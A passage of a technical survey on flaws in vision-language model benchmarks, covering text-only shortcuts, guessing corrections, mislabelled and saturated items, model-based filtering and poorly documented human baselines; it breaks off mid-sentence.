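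If GPT-4o either knew an answer or guessed blindly, its corrected score would be the same with four options as with ten. The score fell with ten, which suggests that some of its correct answers with four options came from partial knowledge, such as ruling out two options and guessing between the others. The new distractors may also have misled it. Yue and colleagues estimated people's scores from the older MMMU results instead of testing anyone on the new items, so nobody knows how much harder ten options make the questions for people.

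In the last row, the question is moved inside the image, so the model also has to read it there. GPT-4o lost 4 corrected points on this version, but LLaVA-OneVision-72B lost 16. A model may score low here because it can't read text from a photograph of a screen, even if it understands the subject and the diagram.

### Text-only scores in 2026

*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan et al., 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 18 benchmarks without the images. Each model answered each of the 23,250 items eight times. Average accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, which asks about school science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU. *MMGist* removed an item if its average accuracy across the models exceeded 50%, or 80% for yes-or-no questions. This took out 9,465 items (40.7%) before two further filters for other faults.

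These thresholds are strict in some cases. A model that rules out two of four options and guesses between the other two is right half the time, which puts the item exactly on the borderline. For yes-or-no items, if text-only models tend to answer "yes", the filter removes items labelled "yes" and keeps those labelled "no". A model could then score well on the remaining items by habitually answering "no".

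*Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on three video benchmarks with neither video nor subtitles. One of the benchmarks, VideoMME, was meant to exclude questions that a model could answer without the video, and its paper reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored under 15% on text alone. *Watch Before You Answer* measured 41.4% for the same model.

The earlier figure is oddly low, because random guessing on VideoMME gives 25%. Refusals that the scorer counted as wrong may explain it, or the filtering may have lowered the score. If designers remove the questions that a model got right, the model will do badly on the rest even if it was only guessing. This selection against models makes a benchmark look more dependent on images than it is.

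Newer models score higher without the video. On VideoMME, GPT-4o scored 47.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 58.2%. On VideoMMMU, which tests knowledge from educational videos, they scored 38.6% and 61.1%. Zhang and colleagues take Gemini's scores to mean that more than half of the questions require no video, but this includes lucky guesses. After correction for guessing, Gemini's scores are still 44% on VideoMME, 57% on VideoMMMU and 54% on the third benchmark, MMVU. DeepSeek-V3.1, a language model with no training on images or video, scored 39.0% on VideoMME.

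A text-only filter therefore goes out of date as models learn more. A new model can also score higher on the full benchmark because it knows more, even if it understands video no better. Zhang and colleagues found that larger and newer models did better on text alone, while the gain from seeing the video often stayed flat or shrank.

Text-only scores also depend on whether the instructions require an answer. *MMMU-Pro* required models to answer every question. *Video-Index* (2026), an audit of video benchmarks, told Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 to guess the most likely answer from the question and options. Brown and colleagues counted GPT-4o's refusals as wrong, so the model's 52.3% on MMMU would probably have been higher if it had always guessed.

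*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used 540 images and their questions from 21 benchmarks. On the original questions, six open models scored between 40% and 69% with the image and between 5% and 9% without it. By contrast, the MMGist models averaged 66.7% without images on AI2D, one of the 21 sources. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so either few of the questions offered options or the models often declined to answer. The difference between the studies is probably due partly to the answer format and to the smaller models in the 2026 study.

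Singla and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new questions about the same images. Accuracy with the image was lowest on questions that Gemini wrote from the image without seeing the original question. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 69.3% on the original questions to 42.0% on these. These questions gave fewer verbal hints, but a language model also rated them as much harder, 4.07 out of 5 against about 2.50, so the drop doesn't show how much the hints had helped.

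### How models answer without the image

A shortcut is a cue that leads to the right answer without the ability the item is meant to test. *TopoPerception* (Zhou, Zheng and Zhao, 2025) distinguishes semantic shortcuts, which are visible in a single item, from statistical shortcuts, which are patterns across many items.

Zhang and colleagues found four common kinds of semantic shortcut in video questions:

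- **Wording.** One question asks how a cookie changes after someone decorates it. The word "decorated" suggests the answer, that it becomes more colourful.
- **Knowledge.** Another asks what a person relies on for support while descending a cliff. The answer is a rope.
- **Elimination.** A question about where someone pours cooking oil offers the sink, the floor, the counter and the wok. The first three would be wasteful or a mistake.
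- **Typical scenes.** A model guesses that a cat in a video is grooming itself, because cats often do.

On VideoMMMU and MMVU, knowledge was the most common kind. Brown and colleagues found signs of this on MMMU by testing three versions of the VLM LLaVA-OneVision with language models of different sizes. Text-only scores rose with the size of the language model, and moving to a larger one raised the full score by more than adding the images did. On VSI-Bench, text-only scores stayed flat as the language model grew, and the gains came from the videos.

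VSI-Bench instead has statistical shortcuts, such as the excess of "2" among its counting answers. A model can learn this shortcut only by seeing the answers to other questions made in the same way.

### Training a predictor on the test's own text

An ordinary text-only test is therefore poor at finding statistical shortcuts, so Brown and colleagues designed a second test to find them. They split a benchmark's questions into five parts, train the language model Qwen2-7B on the text and recorded answers of four parts, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this until they have scored all five parts, so the model is never tested on a question it was trained on. They then compare its score with that of the same model before training. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability the model gives to the correct option. For numerical questions, it is the mean relative accuracy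 that VSI-Bench uses.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training on the other parts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU (validation, multiple choice) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with large gains from training both generate their questions from templates. MMStar serves as a control because its designers had already removed questions that language models could answer without the image. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, so an ordinary text-only test would suggest that the two are about equally hard to answer without visual input. Training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions. Brown and colleagues computed these gains from unrounded scores.

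CV-Bench shows the same problem. GPT-4o scored 44.8% on it without images, barely above the 41.8% expected from guessing. Brown and colleagues also trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on simple features of the questions, and it scored 56.1%. On MMMU, by contrast, training on the test's text added little, even though GPT-4o could answer half of the questions without images. GPT-4o's success came mostly from general knowledge, so rebalancing the answers would not remove it.

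The random forest is generally weaker than a language model, but its results are easier to explain. On VSI-Bench's questions about object size, nearly all of the random forest's predictive power came from one feature, the average size of that type of object. Dishwashers are all about the same size, so a model can estimate the length of one with little help from the video. Designers can drop such objects or choose unusual examples.

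The score after training doesn't predict what any particular model would get on the benchmark, because a model taking the test doesn't see the answers to the other questions. It estimates how much a model could gain from training on questions made with the same templates, which developers can easily produce. Part of the gain can also come from several questions being about the same room. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a room in the same part of the data, the random forest's score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0% to 38.8%, while the language model's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

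They then used what they had learned to write filters by hand for each type of question in VSI-Bench, which removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. The model they had trained on template questions scored 57.1% with the video and 44.7% without it on the full benchmark. On the remaining questions it scored 48.7% and 32.0%, so the gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4, so the increase came from which questions the filters removed. But the filters also changed the mix of questions, removing 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones, and pruning can introduce new patterns in the remaining answers.

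### What the gap between the two scores measures

If a model scores 70% with the images and 40% without them, the images changed its answer from wrong to right on at least 30% of the items. The share can be higher because the images may also have changed some answers from right to wrong.

Let $G$ be the share of items that the model gets right only with the image (gains), and $L$ the share that it gets right only without it (losses). Items that it gets right both times add equally to both scores, so they cancel:

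$$A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}} = G - L$$

Here $G - L = 30\%$. Since $L$ can't be negative, $G$ is at least 30%. It is at most 60%, because only 60% of the items were wrong without the image. Narrowing this range further requires the results for each item, not just the two accuracy scores.

Guessing is one reason why the gap between accuracy with and without the image can understate the image's contribution. Suppose that the items have four options and the model guesses at random whenever it can't work out the answer. Without the image, it works out 20% of the answers and guesses a quarter of the other 80% correctly, for an accuracy of 40%. With the image, it works out 60% and guesses a quarter of the other 40% correctly, for an accuracy of 70%. If the 60% includes the original 20%, the image let the model work out another 40% of the answers, but accuracy rose by only 30 points because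 the model had already guessed a quarter of those answers correctly.

Adding visual input can lower accuracy substantially. *Video-Index* reports 29.7% accuracy without the video and 15.7% with 32 frames on LongTimeScope, a benchmark of very long videos. On LEMONADE, another video benchmark, accuracy was 41.7% without the video and 32.3% with one frame. A few frames from a long video may miss the moment the question is about, and a model that relies on them may then do worse than one that guesses from the wording. Accuracy can therefore be the same with and without the image even when the image changes many answers, as long as it spoils as many as it corrects.

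The paired test that *Video-Index* uses, McNemar's test, looks only at the items whose result changed. With $b$ gains and $c$ losses, counted in items, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Twelve gains and four losses give $64/16 = 4$, just above 3.84, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. Sixty gains and 52 losses also differ by eight but give only $64/112$, or about 0.6, because eight is small compared with the 112 answers that changed. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which studies how well AI judges find the step where an AI agent went wrong, also subtracts losses from gains to compare a judge with a simple predictor. It reports losses separately because a score on only the items that the predictor gets wrong leaves out the losses.

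### Items that a model can answer without the image

If a model answers a question correctly without the image, it may still use the image when it has one. In the Grange question, a VLM could recognise the farmer in the cartoon, remember the history, or do both, and the accuracy score would be the same. *Auditing Failure Attribution* makes the general point that success with part of the input shows that a cue exists, but not that models use it.

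Language researchers had already found this problem in natural language inference, where a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. Classifiers that read only the second sentence did better than chance, although the task should require both. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) discusses a proposal to check for such reliance with counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the same item. For images, this would mean keeping the question and changing the picture so that the right answer changes. If the video is changed so that the person pours the oil into the sink, a model that still answers "the wok" is relying on the text. The second version of VQA does something close to this by pairing each question with similar images that have different answers.

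There is some evidence that training on items with text shortcuts teaches models to rely on them. Zhang and colleagues trained the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a popular set of 263,071 questions about videos and images, and its average score on the three video benchmarks fell from 54.6% to 52.0%. When they instead trained the original model on only the 181,710 questions that GPT-5 mini had failed to answer from text, it scored 56.8%. On the test questions that GPT-5 mini couldn't answer without the video, the full training set lowered the score from 42.9% to 41.7%, and the filtered set raised it to 45.2%. These results suggest that the text-solvable questions did harm, but they don't show how often the trained model ignored the video.

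Language models often answer correctly from text because the scene is typical, so removing every item they can answer tends to leave unusual scenes and questions with surprising answers. The resulting benchmark is a better test of whether a model uses the image, but a poorer guide to how it would perform on ordinary pictures.

### Items that a model can't answer without the image

An item can also pass a text-only test and still have a shortcut in the image. BLINK's depth questions, for example, are worded almost identically, so the text gives a language model no clue to the answer and it scores about 50%. But always picking the lower circle would probably beat chance, and a text-only test can't detect that shortcut.

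Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, looked for such cues by removing the question instead. Their benchmark, PoVisLE, tests knowledge of Polish culture and language with questions that people wrote. They rewrote or removed questions that models could answer without the image. They also reviewed multiple-choice items that models often solved from the image and options alone, and revised them by, for example, writing more plausible distractors.

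Six leading model configurations scored between 45% and 66% on the multiple-choice items when they saw the image, question and options. Without the question, they scored between 39.5% and 56.0%, a drop of only 5 to 17 points. With the question but not the image, they scored between 4% and 29%. Random guessing would score 0.38%, because a model gets credit only if it is right in every rotation of the options.

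A model can sometimes answer correctly without seeing the question because only one option matches anything in the picture, as when a photograph shows a dish and the options are four dishes. This is a legitimate way to answer an item that tests recognition, but it is a shortcut on an item that is supposed to test reasoning about Polish customs.

Some cues can be used only with both parts of the input. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this with an artificial dataset for natural language inference. The experimenters put one code word in each of the two sentences. Each of the nine pairs of code words identifies one label, with three pairs per label. Neither code word is enough to work out the label, so in the strictest version of the dataset a classifier that reads one sentence can do no better than chance. A system that reads both can get every answer right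 by looking up the code, without understanding either sentence. A VLM benchmark could have a similar pattern that neither a text-only nor an image-only test would reveal, for instance if the correct answer were usually the largest object for one type of question and the object in the centre for another.

Zhou and colleagues designed TopoPerception to rule out shortcuts. Every item has the same question and the same five options, so a model can't work out the answer from the text. The images are computer-generated patterns that differ in how their parts connect, a property that depends on the whole pattern rather than on any small region. This also excludes the local cues found in some earlier tests of global perception. For example, a model can tell a circle from a square by the curvature of a short piece of the outline, and can show that two points in a maze are connected by finding a single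 path.

On the easiest level, with 300 images, seven models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 12% and 33.3%. Only three of the five options are ever correct, so always choosing the same one of those three would score 33.3%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models could not perceive the overall structure of an image. The scores support this for these patterns, but they are weaker evidence about how the models perceive ordinary scenes, because the patterns look nothing like the photographs and diagrams that VLMs mostly train on.

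## What item-by-item audits find: wrong labels, ambiguous questions and saturated items

Items can have faults that a text-only test isn't designed to detect. The recorded answer may be wrong, the question may have two good answers, or the item may no longer distinguish between current models because they all get it right. Auditors look for these faults by checking models' answers item by item instead of averaging the scores.

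### MMGist's three filters

The text-only filter was the first of three that Yuan and colleagues used to build MMGist. Together, the filters removed more than two thirds of the original 23,250 items.

| Filter | Items removed | Items remaining | Share of the original pool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can answer without the image | 9,465 | 13,785 | 59 |
| Nearly all models answer correctly with the image | 4,954 | 8,831 | 38 |
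| Reviewers confirm a defect | 1,569 | 7,262 | 31 |

For the second filter, 12 VLMs from five companies answered each item eight times with the image. Yuan and colleagues removed an item as saturated if average accuracy was above 90%. In the original pool, 49.7% of items exceeded that threshold. CountBench, which asks how many objects are in a photograph, lost 74.1% of the items left after the first filter. ZeroBench lost none, which is unsurprising because its builders designed it to be too hard for current models.

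The third filter looked for wrong labels, ambiguous questions and scoring rules that reject correct answers, for example because of rounding. Five automatic rules flagged 5,477 of the 8,831 items as suspicious, including items that all 12 models failed and items where most answers agreed on something other than the label. Five VLMs then judged each flagged item, read one another's verdicts and judged again. Human experts reviewed the items in which at least three VLMs found a defect, and confirmed 1,569 defects.

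The judges saw the label, the models' answers and each other's first verdicts, so their three votes were not independent. People reviewed only what the judges passed on, so any defect the judges missed stayed in the benchmark.

All 12 models failed on 695 items in the original pool. Reviewers found defects in about 193 of these (27.8%). The other 500 or so are either hard or have defects that the reviewers missed.

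### Stable rankings and lower scores

Yuan and colleagues tested 27 models on both the original pool and the final 7,262 items. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.98, where 1 means the same order. The top four models kept their places, and 21 of the 27 moved by at most one place. The average score fell from 62.0% to 41.7%.

| Model | Original pool (%) | MMGist (%) | Change in rank |
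|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.3 | 65.2 | 1 to 1 |
| GPT-5 | 70.0 | 49.8 | 5 to 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3 | 30.3 | 18 to 22 |
| Average of 27 models | 62.0 | 41.7 | |

Either set would lead to nearly the same choice of model, but the two give very different estimates of how well VLMs understand images. Yuan and colleagues say that the original scores were inflated, which is fair for items that models can answer without the image. However, the lower score is not simply a corrected version of the higher one, because removing saturated items also lowers the average, and some of those items may be good tests of vision that models now pass.

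Removing saturated items can also widen the gap between models and people. Suppose a model and people both score 98% on the saturated half of a benchmark, while on the other half the model scores 82% and people score 92%. The gap is five points over the whole benchmark (90% against 95%) but ten points once the saturated half is removed. A human score from the original benchmark therefore can't serve as the baseline for a filtered version.

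After filtering, Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over GPT-5 also grew from 7.3 to 15.4 points. Yuan and colleagues report that the filters improved discrimination between models by 78%, but their measure divides the spread of scores by the average, so part of that increase comes from the average falling by a third. The standard deviation, calculated from the published scores, rose from 9.6 to 11.5 points, about 20%.

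A benchmark on which models score low may still be poor at separating them. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 158 benchmarks using scores from the technical reports of 117 models. On ZeroBench, the average score, weighted towards stronger models, was about 14%, but the middle 80% of scores spanned only 19 points, and only six models had reported a result.

### DatBench and its judge

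Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, cleaned 33 datasets to make a suite called DatBench. They used 27 models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial systems. Where possible, they replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. This lowered average accuracy on AI2D, a dataset of school science diagrams, from 77.56% to 40.53%.

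One audit removed questions that models could answer without the image, then flagged every remaining item that all the models had failed. GPT-5.2 examined each flagged item and its recorded answer, and rejected items it judged mislabelled, ambiguous or impossible to answer at the image's resolution.

| Dataset | Items | Failed by all models | Rejected by GPT-5.2 | Share of all items rejected (%) |
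|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 214,354 | 2,297 | 1,585 | 0.7 |
| MMBench | 4,329 | 152 | 107 | 2.5 |
| AI2D | 3,088 | 342 | 131 | 4.2 |
| ChartQAPro | 1,948 | 693 | 335 | 17.2 |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 855 | 420 | 24.3 |
| MME-RealWorld, driving | 5,004 | 2,560 | 2,198 | 43.9 |
| MME-RealWorld, surveillance | 2,694 | 1,555 | 1,342 | 49.8 |

GPT-5.2 rejected about half of the flagged items in MMMU-Pro and 86% of those in the two MME-RealWorld sets. MMGist's reviewers confirmed defects in only 27.8% of the items that all their models failed. Both the datasets and the methods differ. Joshi and colleagues let GPT-5.2 decide which items to reject and preferred losing good items to keeping bad ones.

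Their figures for MME-RealWorld, which asks about small objects in large images, may therefore be too high. GPT-5.2 rejected 1,015 of the surveillance items at least partly because the resolution was too low. Some of those objects may be invisible to anyone, but a person who zooms in may be able to see others that GPT-5.2 cannot. The benchmark's builders most wanted items of this second kind.

Joshi and colleagues then picked a smaller set of items that best separated strong models from weak ones. They scored each item by its point-biserial correlation,

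$$r_{pb} = \frac{\bar{s}_1 - \bar{s}_0}{\sigma}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where $\bar{s}_1$ is the average overall score of the models that got the item right, $\bar{s}_0$ is that of the models that got it wrong, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the overall scores, and $q$ is the share of models that got it right. A high value means that strong models tend to pass the item and weak ones tend to fail it. Items that every model fails can't separate models at all, so Joshi and colleagues reserved up to 20% of each set for failed items that GPT-5.2 had approved.

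A high rank correlation is weak evidence that a selection of items is good, because even a random sample puts models in roughly the right order when they range from weak to strong. This applies to MMGist's correlation of 0.98, since its 27 models range from very small open models to leading commercial ones.

Absolute scores are much more sensitive to the selection. On counting, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 80.4% on the original datasets, 76.5% after cleaning and 92.4% on the final selection. Its score fell after cleaning, so the rise came from choosing items that separate models well, although Joshi and colleagues attribute the higher counting scores to the removal of wrong labels. If people scored 95% on every version, this model would be 2.6 points behind them on the final selection and 18.5 points behind on the cleaned datasets.

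### How wrong labels limit the score

If a share $e$ of a benchmark's labels is wrong, an answerer that gives the true answer to a share $t$ of the items scores

$$a = (1-e)\,t + e\,m$$

where $m$ is how often it gives the recorded wrong answer on mislabelled items. With 6% wrong labels, someone who never makes a mistake scores 94%, and someone who is right 95% of the time scores a little over 89%. According to *Jais 3* (2026), a report on Arabic language models, the builders of the text exam ArabicMMLU estimate that wrong answer keys limit scores on it to about 96%.

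A model that scores above this limit must be reproducing some of the wrong answers. It may have seen them in training, or it may make the same mistakes as the annotators. The extra points are therefore not evidence that it is better than a person who scores at the limit.

Scoring rules can lower the limit further. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) examined answers that automatic scorers had marked wrong. On ST-VQA, which tests reading text in photographs, an AI judge accepted 28% to 48% of these answers, depending on the model. Counting the accepted answers as correct raised scores by 7.5 to 10.8 points.

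Wrong labels are especially common among the items that models fail. Guo (2026) measured this in *Hard or Mislabeled?* using ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. People had already relabelled all of these images for two other teams. By the newer relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. All 66 image classifiers in Guo's main group failed on the same 1,892 images, and 61% of those had wrong labels. These classifiers are not VLMs, but the reasoning applies to any model.

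Let $\pi$ be the share of wrong labels in the whole set, $f$ the share of images that all the models fail, and $c$ the share of mislabelled images that all the models fail. The share of wrong labels among the failures is

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

With $\theta$ = 61%, $\pi$ = 11.1% and $f$ = 3.8%, $c$ is about 21%. The same calculation gives about 1.7% for correctly labelled images, so a mislabelled image was about 12 times as likely to defeat every classifier. Only 11% of the failures were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is the kind of failure the builder of a hard test wants.

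Guo also corrected the labels of ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that an earlier model had misclassified. About half of its images come from ImageNet, and 32% of those have no correct label among the accepted answers. Adding the correct answers raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. On the images that contain an ImageNet category, accepting only the correct answers raised it from 64.3% to 65.3%. This gain was smaller because the model also lost the points it had earned by matching wrong labels. Under this stricter scoring, models in the top ten moved by at most two places. As with MMGist, the correction affected scores more than rankings.

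### Finding wrong labels from models' answers

When nearly all models disagree with a label in the same way, the label is suspect. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026), which ranks VLMs by the cues they rely on, audited 837 items on which nearly all models disagreed with the label. The auditor judged 722 of these labels wrong, compared with 6 of 218 in a random control group.

But models can also agree on a wrong answer. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues analysed three models' answers to the 1,500 items of MMStar. On 134 items, all the readable answers agreed with each other but not with the label. These items were most common in the perception categories, at 11.6% and 14.4%, and least common in mathematics and reasoning, at 4.4% to 6.8%. Either perception items have more wrong labels, or the models share more visual weaknesses.

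Degtiarev and colleagues measured how often models share mistakes by looking at items that two models had both got wrong. The two chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the items. A unanimous answer from three models is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. The researchers treat the 134 items as candidates for human review.

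Audits that start from model failures also miss wrong labels that models have learned to reproduce. *Jais 3* notes that its own audit does not detect defects in items that all the selected models answer correctly. These audits don't measure how many labels are wrong overall, either. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a long-document benchmark, drew its corrections from questions that one system had answered confidently but scored zero on. The paper says that the error rate of the whole set remains unmeasured and that finding it would take a random sample.

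### When annotators disagree

Some questions have no single right answer because reasonable people answer them differently. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that researchers too often treat this disagreement as noise, when much of it reflects subjective judgement or several plausible answers.

Guo found that for 19% of VQA v2 questions, fewer than half of the ten annotators had given the official answer, which is the most common one. Keeping only the questions that models fail raises this share. It was 66% among the questions that all six VLMs in Guo's test failed.

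Disagreement among people lowers human scores more than it lowers the highest score a model can reach. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items and uses the majority's answer as the label. Everyone agrees on 80 items, and people split 60 to 40 on the other 20. An average person scores 92%, with 80 points from the first group and 12 from the second. A model that has learned to predict the majority's answer scores 100%, although it may see nothing in the images that people miss. VQA's scoring rule reduces this effect by requiring agreement with only three people.

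One way to handle disagreement is to score disputed questions differently. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, tried this with 300 TikTok posts about a 2024 state election in Germany. Annotators had answered five yes-or-no questions about each post, such as whether it was political or intolerant. Ruiz and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

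where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The question about political content had an alpha of 0.81 and the one about the state of Saxony 0.74. Both were above the usual threshold of 0.667, so Ruiz and colleagues compared the models' answers with the majority label. The other three questions, including the one about intolerance (0.48), were below the threshold.

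For these three, the Brier score is the average squared difference between how often a model said "yes" over five runs and the share of annotators who said "yes". If three of five annotators call a post intolerant and the model says so in every run, ordinary accuracy counts the answer as right, but the squared difference is $(1 - 0.6)^2 = 0.16$.

Qwen 2.5 VL with 7 billion parameters did much worse than the 72-billion version on the Saxony question, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.40 against 0.84. On intolerance, the smaller version was closer to the annotators, with a Brier score of 0.12 against 0.20. The larger version was slightly closer on the other two disputed questions, so the results don't show that smaller models generally handle disagreement better. Always reporting a 50% chance would give a Brier score of at most 0.25, so a low score may come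 from hedging. The 27-billion version of Gemma 3 scored above 0.25 on two of the three disputed questions.

Ruiz and colleagues conclude that benchmarks with only consensus labels can overstate models' abilities in subjective areas. Their evidence comes from one dataset and two model families. Most benchmark items ask about facts, such as how many boats are in a picture, and disagreement about facts more often means that somebody made a mistake.

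### Selection against models

Benchmark builders can also deliberately choose questions that models get wrong, to keep a benchmark from saturating. Yin, Krishnakumar and colleagues (2026) used a mild form of this in *WorldBench*. They collected images for 2,000 visual concepts, from crabs to shopping-cart pages, and wrote a four-option question about each image. Annotators tried each question on three or four leading models and revised it until at least one model failed.

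The best of the 15 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 64.0%. Yin and colleagues describe the questions as intuitive for people but report no human accuracy, so WorldBench does not measure the gap between models and people.

Keeping only the items a model got wrong can make the gap between the model and people look much larger than it is. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 1,000 items correctly, and people score 90%. The model fails about 300 items, and a benchmark builder keeps only those. The model scores 0% on its recorded answers to these items and people still score 90%, so the gap appears to be 90 points. If the model answers the 300 items again, it gets about 210 right, or 70%. The real gap is still 20 points, because the 300 items are no harder for the model than the rest.

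If the model always gets the same 700 items right and the same 300 wrong, the builder has found a real weakness. The model scores 0% on those 300 items, so the gap there is 90 points, although it is still 20 points across all 1,000.

Most models are probably somewhere in between. If $p_i$ is the model's chance of answering item $i$ correctly, its expected score on a second attempt at the items it failed is

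$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i (1-p_i)}$$

If the model's probability $p_i$ of answering item $i$ correctly is 0.9 for half of the items and 0.5 for the other half, it scores 70% overall on average. On a second attempt at the items it failed, it scores about 57% on average.

WorldBench's rule has a smaller effect because only one model has to fail. If four models each had an independent 70% chance of answering each item correctly, 76% of the items would be failed by at least one model. On those items, each model would score about 61% on the first attempt and 70% on a second. Yin and colleagues seem to have tested the models again, with a common prompt, after writing the questions. If so, the published scores avoid this distortion.

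Retesting models doesn't separate hard items from mislabelled ones. When Guo showed classifiers eight new random crops of the images that all 66 had failed, they gave the original label only 0.7% of the time. The failures were consistent, but 61% of the labels were wrong. People who were right on 90% of correctly labelled images would score only about 35% on such a set. A builder therefore needs to retest people as well as models on the selected items, rather than reuse the earlier human score.

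### Does filtering tie a benchmark to particular models?

A benchmark filtered using models' answers partly reflects those models. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel of models would have kept different items and that new models will saturate some of the current ones, and they suggest repeating the process regularly. Joshi and colleagues expect their most discriminating items to change for models larger than the ones they used. WorldBench changed its test models as newer ones came out, so its questions don't all reflect the same standard of difficulty.

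Small changes in the panel of models can change the result. Degtiarev and colleagues found that on 20.2% of MMStar items, their three models were, on average, no more accurate with the image than without it. When they left out one model, the figure rose to between 25.5% and 34.4%, depending on which one. Most of the variation disappeared once they subtracted the share expected by chance.

Different models fail on many of the same items, so the choice of panel matters less than it might. Using one family of classifiers, Guo fitted a curve that predicts the share of wrong labels from how few images pass a filter. The curve predicted the results for two other families to within 2.4 percentage points on average, but it was less reliable on new images. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet, it predicted 46% wrong labels among the images that all 66 classifiers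 failed, but the actual figure was 67%.

A fixed panel is adequate for ranking models of about the same generation. It is a bigger problem for comparisons with people, because the panel determines which abilities remain in the benchmark. MMGist keeps 96.0% of ZeroBench's items and 15.7% of MMMU's, so it gives more weight to puzzles that models fail and less to academic questions that they can answer. People might score higher or lower on that mix than on the original benchmarks.

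Human review after filtering can remove many of the flawed items. For ImageNet-A, people chose clear pictures of single objects from images that a classifier had got wrong. In Guo's check, one annotator who did not see the models' answers found wrong labels in 10% of the ImageNet-A images they could decide on, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. Guo also took 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had misclassified, and kept only the 444 that both human relabellings agreed showed just the labelled object. Models not used in the filtering scored 22% on all 5,735 images and 44% on the 444, which were still hard.

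## Who the humans were and how their score was computed

A human baseline usually comes from a small experiment. The human score of 99.19% on BLINK's depth task comes from two of the benchmark's authors, who gave 248 answers between them and made two mistakes. MMMU's 88.6% for the best human expert combines the answers of 30 students, one from each subject. Results tables usually don't include these details, though each affects how far a model seems to be from people.

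### What benchmark papers report about their human baselines

*HumanVQA* audits 101 papers that introduce benchmarks in VLMEvalKit, a toolkit for running VLMs on many benchmarks. The auditors recorded whether each paper had a human baseline, how many people took part, how accurate they were, and how they viewed the images. A language model helped find the relevant passages, and the auditors checked every entry by hand.

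| What the paper reports | Papers | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No human baseline | 52 | 51.5 |
| A human score, but not the number of people | 28 | 27.7 |
| A human baseline and the number of people | 21 | 20.8 |
| A time limit for the people | 1 | 1.0 |
| The screen resolution | 1 | 1.0 |

Only MMLongBench-Doc, a test on long documents, reports a time limit, and only V\*, a test of finding small details in large images, reports a screen resolution. Of the 47 papers that state a human accuracy, 40 report one above 70%.

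The auditors point out that these are gaps in documentation and that the studies themselves may have been careful. But a reader of the 28 papers in the second row can't tell whether the score comes from one person or a hundred. The shares apply to the benchmarks in one popular toolkit and may differ for less widely used ones.

Other parts of AI evaluation have a written standard for reporting human baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), written after consulting 23 experts, covers tests of whether AI models could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. It says that authors who use a human baseline should describe who the people were and how they recruited them, give performance statistics, explain any differences between the human and AI tests, and say how they got people to perform. Authors without a human baseline should explain why one would be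 inappropriate or infeasible and offer another comparison. None of these requirements is specific to chemistry or biology, and most of the 101 benchmark papers would fail the first.

### Two authors per task on BLINK

Fu and colleagues computed the human score on 13 of BLINK's 14 tasks by averaging the scores of two coauthors who answered the questions. The published percentages are consistent with this. For example, the functional correspondence task asks which point on a second object serves the same purpose as a marked point on the first. It has 130 questions, so two people would give 260 answers, and the human score of 80.77% equals 210 correct answers out of 260.

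Authors who take the test know things a newcomer would have to work out from the wording of the question, such as that "left" means clockwise in the multi-view task and that a good box touches an object's outermost pixels. For BLINK, they also checked all the data by hand to remove ambiguous items, so some of them may have seen the questions, or even the labels, before they took the test. Both effects would raise the human score.

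The two authors agreed with each other on 80% to 99% of items, depending on the task. Agreement was lowest on art style and functional correspondence. It puts a ceiling on accuracy, because when two people give different answers, at most one of them is right. If they agree on a share $A$ of the items, their average accuracy is at most

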